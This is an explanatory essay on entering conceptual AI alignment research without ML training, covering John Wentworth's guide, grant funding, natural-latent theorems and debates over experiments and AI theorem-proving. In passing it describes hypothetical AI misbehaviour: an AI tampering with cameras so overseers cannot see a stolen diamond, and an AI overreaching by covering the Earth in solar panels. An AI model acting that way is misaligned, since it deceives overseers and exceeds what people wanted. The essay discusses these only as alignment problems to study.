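# Independent and conceptual alignment research as a route for people without machine-learning training

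## What the route is, and John Wentworth's 2021 guide to it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what people want. It is hard partly because nobody can list everything they want. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, gave an example in Daniel Filan's interview *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Someone asks an AI how to make a material with very unusual properties, but doesn't think to tell it not to cover the Earth in solar panels to power the process.

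Much alignment research is empirical. Researchers train models, test them and study their internals, which requires machine learning (ML) training, meaning education or work experience in building, training and experimenting on neural networks. Conceptual alignment research is the search for the right definitions, framings and theory, mostly without experiments on models. Its typical subject is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and world models are in any physical form, from bacteria to computer programs. Biologists talk about *E. coli* as if it gathered information about nearby sugar, kept a picture of its surroundings and decided where to swim, but the equations they write for it only describe chemical levels rising and falling. Wentworth complained to Filan that nobody knew how to get from those equations to the bacterium's goal, and that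 the same problem exists for neural networks.

Some people with no ML training enter the field through conceptual work. They pick their own theoretical problem, publish on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and live on small grants. The best-known guide to this route is John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), which uses "independent" in two senses. The first is being self-employed, with no employer or supervisor. The second, more demanding sense is working without a ready-made agenda, so that the researcher decides what to work on, why it matters and what would count as success. Wentworth leaves out people who learn under an established researcher, even if they are self-employed on paper, because someone else has made some of these decisions for them.

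### Wentworth's case for outsiders

Wentworth was 29 when he wrote the guide and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. He had an undergraduate degree but had never gone to graduate school. In late 2018 he left a job as a data scientist, tried several things over the following year, and received his first grant in late 2019. He was already writing on LessWrong and working on problems about agency before he quit. He told Filan that he had followed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most associated with agent foundations, since college and had attended its summer programme in 2019. He had also worked through Andrew Ng's older lecture course on machine learning. His career is good evidence that a person can do alignment research without a doctorate, but weaker evidence about people who have never studied ML.

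Wentworth's central argument rests on his view that alignment is a preparadigmatic field, one whose members do not yet share basic concepts, methods or standards of success. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, and Wentworth borrows Kuhn's example of optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from scratch and wrote as much about rival schools as about light. If the field mainly lacks good framings, people hired to carry out an existing agenda are badly placed to supply them, and someone with no commitment to any agenda has an advantage. But a researcher who shares no framework with readers has to explain the framework as well as the result to get useful criticism or funding.

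In May 2022 Wentworth went further, telling Filan that most of the substantive research in alignment was best suited to independents. He said universities encouraged people to do whatever was easy to publish, while Redwood Research and Anthropic were doing "mildly interesting" work that did not attempt the core problems. He expected the independents' advantage to shrink once the field had shared methods and recognised questions, because organisations could then divide up the labour, and he said he was trying to bring that change about.

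The argument shows that newcomers are free to find a new framing, but not that they are good at finding one. Wentworth gives a reason to doubt that they are by quoting Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, who observed that most people who try to go in a new direction end up going in the most obvious one, which everybody has already tried. Much of the method that follows is meant to prevent this.

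### The method, with an example

Suppose a statistical physicist with a doctorate wants to try this route but has never trained a neural network. She is an expert in how a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarize the motions of vast numbers of molecules well enough to predict what a gas will do.

Wentworth would first have her put aside whatever clever idea she came in with. He reasons that only the process of choosing a strategy can improve it, so arguments assembled afterward do not help. He criticizes the academic habit of adding a paragraph about benefits to humanity to a project chosen for other reasons, and warns that grantmakers in this field will mark it down.

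Then she reads. The aim is to learn which strategies have already failed and to pick up enough of the field's vocabulary to explain new ideas in familiar terms. Wentworth suggests skimming a range of research agendas, going deep only into those closest to one's own direction, and asking questions in the comments, where authors often reply. He also recommends the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, though he stops short of calling them required. (One independent researcher, aged 50, answered in the comments that they had never read the Sequences and had no plans to.)

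The physicist had set aside the idea of treating an AI's effect on the world as a disturbance and penalising large disturbances. From her reading, she learns that Alex Turner has already worked on a proposal of this type, called attainable utility preservation. Wentworth's objection, which he put to Filan, is that people sometimes want an AI to help them do something big. A machine built to keep its impact low would make as little as possible of any material that took large amounts of energy to produce, and would work against its owners if they tried to found an industry on it. She may think she can answer this objection, but she now knows she has to address it.

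Wentworth next discusses the Hamming questions: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? They are named after Richard Hamming, who began joining the chemists at lunch at Bell Labs. He asked them what the important problems in chemistry were, a week or so later which important problems they were working on, and eventually why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important. Wentworth thinks the most common mistake among people entering alignment is having no explanation of what the main obstacles are or how their own project would remove one.

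The physicist's answer would be better if it started from the obstacle, which is that nobody can take a complete low-level description of a system and read off what it is tracking or aiming at, so nobody can check the aims of a powerful AI that way. If she said only that her discipline handles large systems and that neural networks are large systems, she would be offering a tool without a problem to use it on. Her plan is to adapt the methods that derive temperature and pressure from the motions of molecules, and use them to find the few variables inside a system that represent the world. This is close to Wentworth's own hypothesis of natural abstraction, that many different minds would arrive at the same high-level summaries of the world, so she would have to say where she differs.

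That leads to what Wentworth calls using your Pareto frontier, a phrase from economics that here means finding a combination of knowledge that nobody else in the field has. His own insights came from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He described to Filan a case where this helped. Economists hold that nobody can reliably extract money from an efficient market, and certain theorems about rational choice seem to imply that anything with this property acts as though it were maximising a single measure of value. Wentworth looked for the measure that a financial market maximises, and eventually found an existing result in economics showing that there need not be one, because the trades a market will accept depend on how wealth has moved among the traders. The theorems had not accounted for this, and it took someone who knew about markets to notice.

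According to Wentworth, most people in alignment have programming skill, some ML experience and a taste for the same blogs. An idea that draws only on that background has probably occurred to someone already. For a person without ML training, this is the most encouraging passage in the guide, because Wentworth treats ML knowledge as common and other knowledge as scarce. It is less encouraging for the physicist, since statistical mechanics is on Wentworth's own list. She would do better to draw on something narrower, such as any work she has done on systems that a steady supply of energy keeps out of equilibrium, as food does for a living cell. She may be the only person in the field who has that knowledge.

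She then writes a public post. Wentworth recommends explaining the intuitions behind the strategy as well as the strategy itself, and starting the post with examples before the general statement, because even technically trained readers skip dense mathematics. He also says a theorist should sketch an experiment that could test the theory. She might open with a bacterium swimming towards a sugar cube, ask which of the cell's thousands of chemical quantities make up its estimate of whether the sugar is increasing, and only then define "estimate" in general. To test her definition, she could simulate a cell in which the right answer is known and see whether the definition finds it. Wentworth warns that experienced researchers ignore most posts but are much more likely to respond to a direct message, so she writes to two or three people whose work resembles hers.

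### Applying for money

The application comes last and takes about a day. Wentworth had one funder chiefly in mind, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grant fund within EA Funds, which is a group of charitable funds connected with the effective altruism movement. Drawing on a conversation with Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, Wentworth describes three ways an applicant could convince them:

- The application itself shows that the writer understands the alignment problem and has a real research strategy.
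- Someone the managers know and trust vouches for the applicant.
- The applicant has posts or comments online that show the same understanding and a real strategy.

He expected most newcomers to depend on their public writing. A newcomer has no one to vouch for them, and very few applications were convincing by themselves, partly because people wrote them as if to an academic funding body. Habryka wished applicants would "pretend they're writing me an email" about their plans. Public writing also helps with the other two over time, since people meet others through their posts and learn from criticism how to explain themselves. The physicist's application can therefore be a short account of what she will do over the next six months and what it will cost, with links to her posts.

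Wentworth guessed that a large majority of people with clear answers to the Hamming questions got funded. In the comments, he reasoned that money was plentiful enough for hits-based grantmaking, in which a funder backs many uncertain projects and expects a few large successes to justify the rest. He had compared notes with Evan Hubinger, a researcher who evaluated grants and disagreed with him about what matters most in alignment. They supposed that they would rank applications differently but mostly agree on which ones deserved money, because each would fund a project that made sense on a view he thought plausible but probably wrong. This was one grantee's impression of funding in 2021, and Wentworth called his advice speculative and said nobody at the fund had endorsed it. The LTFF's managers have since announced that they are shutting it down, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds,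 and a New AI Fund* (2026), so applicants like the physicist would now look to successors such as EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which is open to individuals and typically grants $10,000 to $150,000.

### Whom the guide addresses

Wentworth wrote mainly for people who already had the technical skills, which he said probably meant graduate-level education. He did not ask for a doctorate, and he knew a few people who thought less than a full undergraduate degree could be enough. He hoped to attract somewhat older recruits, such as postgraduates and adjunct professors, because effective altruism had drawn mostly on undergraduates, who had not had time to learn much.

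An applicant with no ML training is in a very different position from one with no technical training. Wentworth's *Study Guide* recommends studying linear algebra, differential equations, mechanics, convex optimisation, Bayesian probability, information theory, algorithms, biology, economics and game theory, with ML as one subject among many. He considers some hands-on ML experience useful for theorists, because existing AI systems provide evidence about agency, as cells and markets do, and he recommends courses in which students build as much as possible from scratch. A physicist already knows most of the subjects on the list and could learn the ML in her spare time. A philosopher or lawyer with no mathematics would need years more study, and the guide offers such a person very little. Wentworth later said that the standard he had in mind was that of a physics postdoc.

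### Cautions from the comments

The most useful reply to the guide came from Steve Byrnes, a physicist in Boston with a job and children, who had entered the field more slowly. He took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019, hoping only to leave helpful comments on other people's posts one day. He wrote an introductory talk and gave it once. He blogged about some original ideas, which turned out to be bad, then spent about a year of his free time blogging about different ones before he applied to the LTFF. The fund turned him down and told him specifically what was missing, but he had little time to act on the advice. Meanwhile, other funders saw his application, and a few months later one of them made an offer. When Byrnes announced that he was going full-time, he attributed his one-year grant to Beth Barnes and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery, in which donors pool their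 money and a draw decides who directs it.

Byrnes kept his salary for the two years between starting the hobby and beginning the paid work in March 2021. He also qualified the advice on the Hamming questions. He wrote that having no answer to them is a mistake for someone asking for a year's pay but perfectly normal for someone who has just begun to look around. Wentworth accepted the point and added a passage from Byrnes's comment to the guide. The LTFF's managers rejected Byrnes's application even though he had been writing publicly for a year, as Wentworth recommended, and it succeeded only because there was a second funder.

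Another commenter worried that readers in love with the idea of being an independent researcher, as the commenter had once been, might give up a salary with too little to fall back on. The commenter suggested planning in advance to look for another job if income has not reached a set level after a certain number of months, and advised people not to try at all if failure would hurt them too much.

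A third commenter argued for staying in academia or industry. Those jobs pay reliably, and researchers can take a paper's acceptance at a good conference as a sign that they are making progress. Supervision also speeds up the slow development of research intuitions, even if the supervisor doesn't work on AI safety. The commenter argued that if the field has no paradigm, as Wentworth says, people should try to give it one by solving concrete technical problems, and that those who stay too long at the level of agendas may get little done. Wentworth wants a paradigm too, so they disagree about how to create one, which a guide to getting started could not settle. The argument about supervision is harder to dismiss, because a lone researcher depends on forum readers for correction, and the 50-year-old independent warned in the same thread that a good new idea might get hardly any response there.

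One reader asked how long a trial would need to last to bring the risk of a mistaken rejection below ten per cent, and suggested eight weeks. Wentworth thought that was short, given how long it takes to get going, and proposed 12 to 16 weeks, though he had no data to support the figure. He added that an account of the applicant's reasoning would do more to prevent a mistaken rejection than an account of the results.

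## What the research consists of: agent foundations as mathematics and physics

In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Alex Altair says he spends his time on agent foundations reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking hard, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. *My research agenda in agent foundations* includes some of the questions he works on. One is how someone could examine an ML system and tell whether it contains an optimizer, a process that steers the world towards particular outcomes. Others are whether a powerful optimizer could exist whose effects stay inside a limited domain, and whether it helps that our universe conserves energy. Much of the difficulty is in defining "optimizer", which he must do before he can prove theorems about any of these questions.

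Wentworth's research with David Lorell on natural abstraction is a good example to examine in detail because it has a definition, a short central proof and a public record of mistakes. The *Natural abstractions* entry in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety* (2025) estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the topic.

### A box of gas

The standard example is a gas in a closed box, which Wentworth uses again in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the latest of his yearly reports. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision made the error ten times larger, an observer who knew the velocities to fifteen decimal places would know nothing useful about them after about fifteen collisions, and a molecule of ordinary air collides billions of times a second.

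Collisions cannot change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box. After a short time, those three numbers contain everything that helps to predict how the gas will behave. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all end up with the same summary, because the chaos in the gas has destroyed all other useful information.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, try to state what is special about such a summary without mentioning gases. They take two parts of the world, X1 and X2, and a "latent", a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. The latent has to meet two conditions:

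- **Mediation:** X1 and X2 are independent given the latent. Someone who knows the temperature of the gas learns nothing more about one region by studying another region far away.
- **Redundancy:** X1 alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X2 alone. A thermometer gives the same reading at either end of the box.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A complete record of X1 is a mediator, since anyone who has it can learn nothing more about X1 from X2. A constant such as the number 7 is redundant, since anyone can work it out from any observation. Meeting both is hard, and for many pairs of variables no interesting natural latent exists.

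### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, with both values equally likely, and someone flips it 100 times and then another 100 times. The two batches of flips are X1 and X2, and the latent is the coin's bias.

Mediation holds exactly. A person who doesn't know the bias and sees 68 heads in the first batch will expect about 70 in the second, but if they already know that the bias is 0.7, they will expect 70 whatever the first batch shows.

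For redundancy, the obvious way to infer the bias from one batch is to see which side came up more often. If the true bias is 0.3, the average number of heads is 30 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), about 4.6, so 50 heads is more than four standard deviations above the average. The exact binomial probability is about 9 in a million for a majority of heads and 13 in a million for a tie. One batch therefore fails to identify the bias about once in 45,000 tries, and by symmetry the same is true when the bias is 0.7. At least one of the two batches fails about once in 23,000 tries.

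So redundancy can hold only approximately, however the flips are analyzed, because either coin can produce any sequence. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall as conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the latent that remains after someone has seen one part. Uncertainty about the coin's bias starts at one bit and falls to about 0.00006 bits after 100 flips.

They work through a harder case, in which the bias could be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. The goal is to recover the median flip of the first batch, which is essentially the side that came up more often. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median, nearly a thousand times as much as in the easy case. This is mostly because the coin might be so close to fair that a different side comes up more often in each batch.

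### The central theorem

Suppose R is a quantity with finitely many possible values, and X1 and X2 each determine R on their own. If X1 and X2 are independent given a variable M, then M also determines R.

To prove it, let R = f(X1) = g(X2), and let p be the probability that R = r given that M = m, for any values r and m. Given m, the events f(X1) = r and g(X2) = r each have probability p, and so does the event that both happen, because all of these are the same event as R = r. But X1 and X2 are independent given m, so the probability of both is also p × p. This means p equals its own square, so it must be 0 or 1. Since the probabilities of all the values of R add up to 1, exactly one value has probability 1. Once M is fixed, R has only one possible value, so M determines R.

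The approximate version matters more in practice because real examples, like the coin, meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell show that the uncertainty about R that remains once M is known is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. For the 1,000-flip batches, this bound is 0.12 bits, and they leave halving it as an exercise for the reader. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so they recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

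This result applies to two minds with different concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make identical predictions and have nothing in common internally. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two batches of flips. Alice thinks in terms of the coin's bias, while Bob has never heard of bias and thinks about where the coin's weight lies and how the thrower's thumb moves. If Bob's picture explains everything the batches have in common, it is an M. Alice's bias is nearly an R, so Bob's picture contains enough information to work out the bias, whatever form that picture takes.

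Alice can have this guarantee only if her concept is a natural latent. Bob might use the complete record of the first batch as his "concept", since that record is a valid mediator. Alice's concept would then have to be computable from the first batch. Bob could also have used the second batch, so her concept must be computable from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

If Bob is an AI and Alice is a person trying to check its aims, she would know which of her own concepts she could hope to find in it, but not where to look, because the theorem shows only that the information is there. The theorem also requires that Bob's picture account for the whole connection between X1 and X2, and that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions. These assumptions are reasonable for coins and gases, but much less obviously true of whatever people mean by "fair" or "harmful".

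### A proof that failed

The short proof gives a misleading idea of how the work usually goes. Wentworth and Lorell had been using a looser kind of natural latent, which they call stochastic. A reader explained it with a bathroom mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goosebumps, both depending on the temperature. Once the mirror has been checked, the skin adds almost nothing to what anyone knows about the temperature, but nobody knows the exact temperature either. The stricter, deterministic kind requires a quantity that either observation pins down, such as whether the temperature is below a certain point. (Another reader noticed that this works only if fogging and goosebumps begin at about the same temperature.)

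They conjectured that wherever the loose kind exists, the strict kind does too, with a comparable error. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty on the problem, and they spent most of four months working on it themselves. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists", and expected the result to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on the subject. The following month, they cited it in the LessWrong introduction to *Natural Latents* to explain why that paper used only the strict kind.

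Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step, and Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it. The theorem about M and R still holds because it doesn't depend on the failed result, but for a year they had no proof that concentrating on the strict kind was safe. The episode is some evidence that forum readers check this mathematics, although the readers who caught the mistake were specialists in the same small area, and others had congratulated Wentworth and Lorell on the result.

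### What Wentworth counts as done and as missing

Wentworth's plan is to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, find a good target among them, and "retarget the search", meaning point the AI's general problem-solving ability at that target. In the 2025 update he calls natural latents a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. He also counts two other pieces of work as done, to varying degrees. One is the Telephone Theorem, that information must be approximately conserved to travel a long way. The other is a set of methods for dividing a summary into components, as when an engineer describes a circuit as separate wires and transistors.

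The list of missing pieces is longer. Natural latents may show which variables belong in a law about gases, but not the law itself. They show what information a summary has to contain, but not how a mind would represent it. Wentworth doesn't know why nearly all technical diagrams are boxes joined by lines, or whether such diagrams can describe everything. He also doesn't know how to go from a summary back to a realistic sample of the molecules.

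All of that concerns what he calls the territory. He would also like to approach the problem from the side of the mind, by training neural networks on images or video of the physical world and looking for regularities in how different networks represent it. He describes this side as much more open. In 2025 he and Lorell moved their main effort from natural latents to finding the next point from which they could make progress, and he wrote that they did not yet know what it would be. The next yearly report is due around the end of 2026.

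One of several objections from commenters on the update was that love and humour may be natural concepts only for minds built like ours. The gas argument doesn't answer this objection, because it relies on showing that physics leaves an observer nothing else to use, and nobody has shown anything similar for love. The objection doesn't affect the theorem, but it threatens the plan, which needs the AI to contain a concept worth aiming at.

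The same commenter thought Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, and had lumped together particular objects, such as one tree, with categories, such as trees, a distinction linguists learn in their first course. Another commenter compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy. This commenter guessed that 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much as Wentworth to the understanding of concepts, but thought Wentworth was very probably among the ten people who had publicly shown the best understanding of alignment.

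In the argument about retargeting, one commenter imagined a clever person alone on an island for 50 years with everything they needed, and asked what small change to the brain would keep them working on a single problem in number theory. The commenter argued that the person would eventually ask why they were doing it, and that an edit to stop them asking would probably ruin their ability to do mathematics. A critic replied that people can easily make plans for goals they don't have, and that these plans aren't much worse than their usual ones, so the planning machinery must be fairly separate from the goals. The first commenter accepted this for about ten minutes of thought but doubted that it would hold over 50 years.

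### The dispute over experiments

Altair maintains that agent foundations differs from both ordinary mathematics and ordinary science. He wants to understand something real, as a scientist does, but he works almost entirely through mathematics and finds it hard even to imagine a relevant experiment. Powerful agents don't exist yet, building one to study would be too dangerous, and he thinks current AI models don't display what he is studying. In his view, researchers already have the facts they need but don't yet understand them. He models his approach on the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

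A commenter who does not work on AI safety replied at length to Altair's post. The commenter argued that humans are fairly intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and that current models are easy to test. If a theory of agency yields no findings about either, there is little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI. The commenter added that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the much larger amount that never did, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. The commenter also noted that Altair doesn't know how far the systems he worries about will behave like agents.

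Someone else answered that Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, information theory, Turing machines and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an irregular crystal all began with somebody thinking. They added that most experiments come to nothing too, so a high failure rate doesn't count against theory in particular. The critic replied that these ideas were accepted because they passed later tests, while scientists threw out the ideas that failed.

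The examples do show that thought can produce important concepts before the decisive experiments, and the critic grants that such thinking is necessary. The disagreement is about checking those concepts against reality, and Altair's comparison with computing weakens his position. He writes that researchers no longer had to consult reality after they had found the right definition of computation, but he also admits that his own field isn't sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. By his own account, then, it is still at the stage where consulting reality would help. Turing also started from something he could observe. In 1936 a "computer" was a person calculating with pencil and paper, and Turing analysed what such a person does in his paper.

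Altair says he speaks only for himself, though he suspects the rest of the field agrees. Wentworth works differently. He expects to learn about abstraction by checking his mathematics against many ordinary physical systems, and when he approaches the subject from the mind, he begins by training networks. He and Lorell also test conjectures numerically, and they noted that stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for in data. The critic's complaint applies less to him, though his best examples so far are still gases, coins and dice, for which everyone already knew the right summary.

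### What AI theorem-proving changes

If agent foundations consisted mainly of proving theorems, AI would be doing most of it by now. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In August, Gowers (2026) had written in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models were still not better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because at their speed they would otherwise have produced many more results than they had.

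In March 2026 a LessWrong user asked, in *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?*, how much current models were helping with theoretical alignment work. The main answer came from someone who works with Lorell, evidently Wentworth, who said that Lorell tried to hand something over to a model about once a day. According to this answer, the models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding relevant known facts, and could sometimes combine a few of them into a dense but conceptually simple proof. On anything novel they were almost always useless, producing words that sounded relevant but made no sense together. A later reply credited them with speeding up coding dramatically. Another question was whether the newer models Fable and Sol were any different on novel theory, and the answer was that it was not yet clear.

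In August 2026, Lorell proved the conjecture that the pair had failed to prove a year earlier, after spending about a month trying different ways of using language models to write the proof in Lean. The proof guarantees that the strict latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the loose one, but numerical tests suggest the true figure is around 2. Others, also using AI, have since reduced the bound to 96. Lorell did not write the argument in prose because he thought it unfit for human readers, and he still wants a simpler proof that would explain why the result is true.

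Wentworth and Lorell chose the definitions and the conjecture themselves. Another researcher had independently written a formal version of the same statement, which made it possible to check that the computer had verified the theorem they meant. When that researcher proposed a stronger and cleaner version, a reader's copy of Claude found a counterexample using only two bits that usually match, and the researcher began looking for a weaker statement. AI now does much of the proving and some of the refuting, so a theorist can quickly learn that a conjecture is wrong. This doesn't settle whether natural latents are the right thing to study, and the researcher who tried to strengthen the theorem doubted that it mattered much to the wider programme.

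The division of labour was similar at Resolution, an AI safety company. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that one researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan for formalising a theorem called the resolution of singularities. The agents then carried out the plan in about a week, using an estimated $135,000 of computing. The theorem underlies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, and Wentworth thinks this theory or something like it is probably necessary for his approach from the mind. A commenter on his 2025 update had raised an objection that checking the theorems by computer cannot answer: the basic theory describes a learner that can compare every possible setting of a network, while real training moves in small steps from the network's current settings.

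Mathematicians have noticed the same gap between proving and the rest of the job. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates that AI raises productivity by only about 50 per cent, because it can do in minutes some things that used to take hours but is still bad at other steps. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls that one of his best theorems takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. Scott Aaronson, introducing Mark Braverman's *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) on his blog, describes deciding which mathematics is interesting as a last area where humans still have an advantage over AI.

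That advantage is weaker in alignment, where a definition can be interesting and still fail to describe any agent. In functional decision theory, the definition itself is in question. Under this theory, which is associated with MIRI, an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. The agent therefore needs to know what would follow if a program that in fact returns 1 had returned 2. The theory's proponents called this an open problem in 2017. jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that the question is not well posed and that nobody can adequately formalise the theory. An AI prover could not start work until someone had said what the question means.

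For now, choosing definitions seems to be the part that people still have to do, but the evidence is a few researchers' experience with models that are improving fast. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) starts from the premise that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics, and "all" would include inventing the concepts. A newcomer who hopes to contribute definitions may have less time than the 2021 guide assumed.

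## How much technical background the work needs, and whether it can be taught

Wentworth invited people into the field in his 2021 guide, but his December 2024 essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem, was much gloomier. He had hoped that alignment would settle on shared concepts and methods and then make faster progress, but he now considered that hope basically dead. He thought most researchers had taken up streetlighting, his term for working on problems because they are easy rather than because they matter. The name comes from the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

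Wentworth doesn't try to prove that most alignment research is like this. He refers doubters to earlier posts, says a full argument would take hundreds of pages, and apologises to the researchers whose thinking he is about to guess at. He wants to explain how the field got into this state and whom it should recruit instead.

### How people end up on easy problems

He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees at a middling university. Each gets a short grant or a place in a programme like MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

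After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly recognizes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he has produced something but can hardly measure whether it affects humanity's survival. If this happens to enough newcomers, most of those who stay in the field will be working on easy problems.

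Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. In his account, the head of a company racing to build powerful AI hears from two safety thinkers, one whose view rules out racing and one whose view might just permit it, and adopts the second view as company policy.

He concedes that the same selection would occur even if the easy problems were the right ones. This selection can explain why a field fills up with easy work, but it isn't evidence that the work is useless.

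The second part of Wentworth's explanation is about one person's thinking. Carol takes up the same problem as Alice, in which an AI guards a diamond and people judge its work through cameras. If the AI tampers with the cameras, the footage can look fine after the diamond has gone, so nobody can notice the failure or train the AI to avoid it. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the cameras at all. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the core of the problem. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she flinches and goes back to something easier.

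She finds her reasons afterwards. She may assume that the tampering won't happen, or say that her work will help with near-term AIs, which can then solve the harder problem. Most often she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful. Wentworth sees little point in arguing her out of any one reason, since she will find another. The theory is very hard to test, because a researcher who has a good reason for choosing an easier problem looks the same as one who has flinched.

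### The "physics postdoc" standard

Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people who look at the hard problems and see a way to start on them. In his experience these are most notably physicists, and he had in mind the sort of people who came to ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He blames their shortage on effective altruism's student clubs, which had become the main way into alignment and mostly attracted ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks that making any progress on the core problems takes roughly "physics postdoc" skill.

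In a comment, he explained that he chose physics postdocs more for the large amount of applied mathematics they know than for their raw intelligence. People usually start making progress by noticing that part of the problem resembles something familiar and borrowing the tools that work there.

The standard concerns skill rather than degrees, since Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree. But he adds that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including ML, doesn't give comparable general skill. He had also tried to train people who lacked the background and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study.

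Wentworth had already asked for something like graduate-level education in the guide, so the requirement rose less than the change of tone suggests. The range of people who might meet it did narrow, though. The guide welcomed unusual combinations of knowledge, but the later essay offers little to an economist or biologist without a physicist's mathematics. In the guide, Wentworth also sent newcomers to the field's forums, whereas in the essay he recommends that physicists form a community mostly separate from the field.

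ML training is no more necessary than it was before. When a commenter asked whether someone could learn the skills outside a university, Wentworth answered that self-study could in principle supply most of the broad technical knowledge, and that when people fail at it, it is mainly because they lose motivation. He suggested practising on interesting unsolved problems, preferably outside AI.

### Replies to the essay

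In LessWrong's review of posts from 2024, one critic gave the essay a negative score and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation. On this view, if two problems matter about equally and one is far easier, people should usually start with the easier one. Wentworth would have to reply that the easy problems matter much less, a claim he chose not to argue for.

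The same critic said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. MATS has said that about 10 per cent of its scholars are postdocs and that it wanted more. With that many postdocs, Alice and Bob can't represent all the scholars, but most newcomers could still fall short of Wentworth's standard, as he believes.

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, compared Wentworth to the older language and vision specialists who insisted that neural networks learned only surface features of language. Those specialists were often right about the faults of particular networks, but neural networks still turned out to be major progress. Gao accepted that most alignment work is poor, but said the same is true of any field and that a field can still advance quickly. Wentworth replied that in alignment, the poor work also attracted the most followers.

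He suggested judging a project by whether it would still be relevant once someone had solved the rest of the problem. Gao said interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, might pass this test. Wentworth agreed that it was plausibly on track to handle the core problems, if the world had about ten times as long as he expected. They therefore disagree about interpretability mainly because they disagree about how much time is left.

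Other commenters disagreed about which skill is scarce. One thought the work depended less on a physicist's kind of ability than on judgement, creativity and a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about ten before special relativity. Another pointed out that people remember the obsessive thinkers who succeeded and forget the rest. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (the program is now called MATS) argues for philosophy of science, on the grounds that people in a preparadigmatic field have to judge methods for themselves.

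A field-builder in France tried selecting for intellect by organising a symposium on corrigibility, the problem of making an AI accept correction, for International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students at the École normale supérieure, one of the country's most selective schools. He reported that the people who succeeded in the field in the long run were instead those who were motivated, reasoned carefully and shared their work online. This is evidence against recruiting on raw ability alone. It is weaker evidence against Wentworth's proposal, because students haven't had the years of study he considers essential, and a colleague of the field-builder noted that their groups had never tried to recruit doctoral students.

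The field-builder's other example fits Wentworth's argument less well. Scott Aaronson, a distinguished theoretical computer scientist, spent time working on safety at OpenAI, and in the field-builder's opinion he did what the essay criticises, applying techniques he already knew. But Wentworth also says that people find footholds by borrowing familiar tools. A physicist who sees a way to start may therefore have found a real way into the problem, or may have found only the part of it that suits the methods of physics.

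People who share Wentworth's pessimism also have this worry. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), tsvibt, who had spent about a decade trying to solve the hard problem, writes that anyone who discusses only neat, mathematical things will be "stumbling around hopelessly under the streetlight". In the comments, tsvibt compares alignment to reaching the Moon with the technology of ancient Greece, and most agent foundations research to mathematicians playing around, whose work eventually leads to calculus and so helps with rockets, but far too slowly.

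His training method needs no physics. A newcomer invents a complete design for a safe AI, finds the fundamental reason it can't work, and repeats this about five times before moving on. He suggests starting with whole designs because someone who works on a single component may never notice that the difficulty has moved to another one. He has taught several people, but says his success is unknown.

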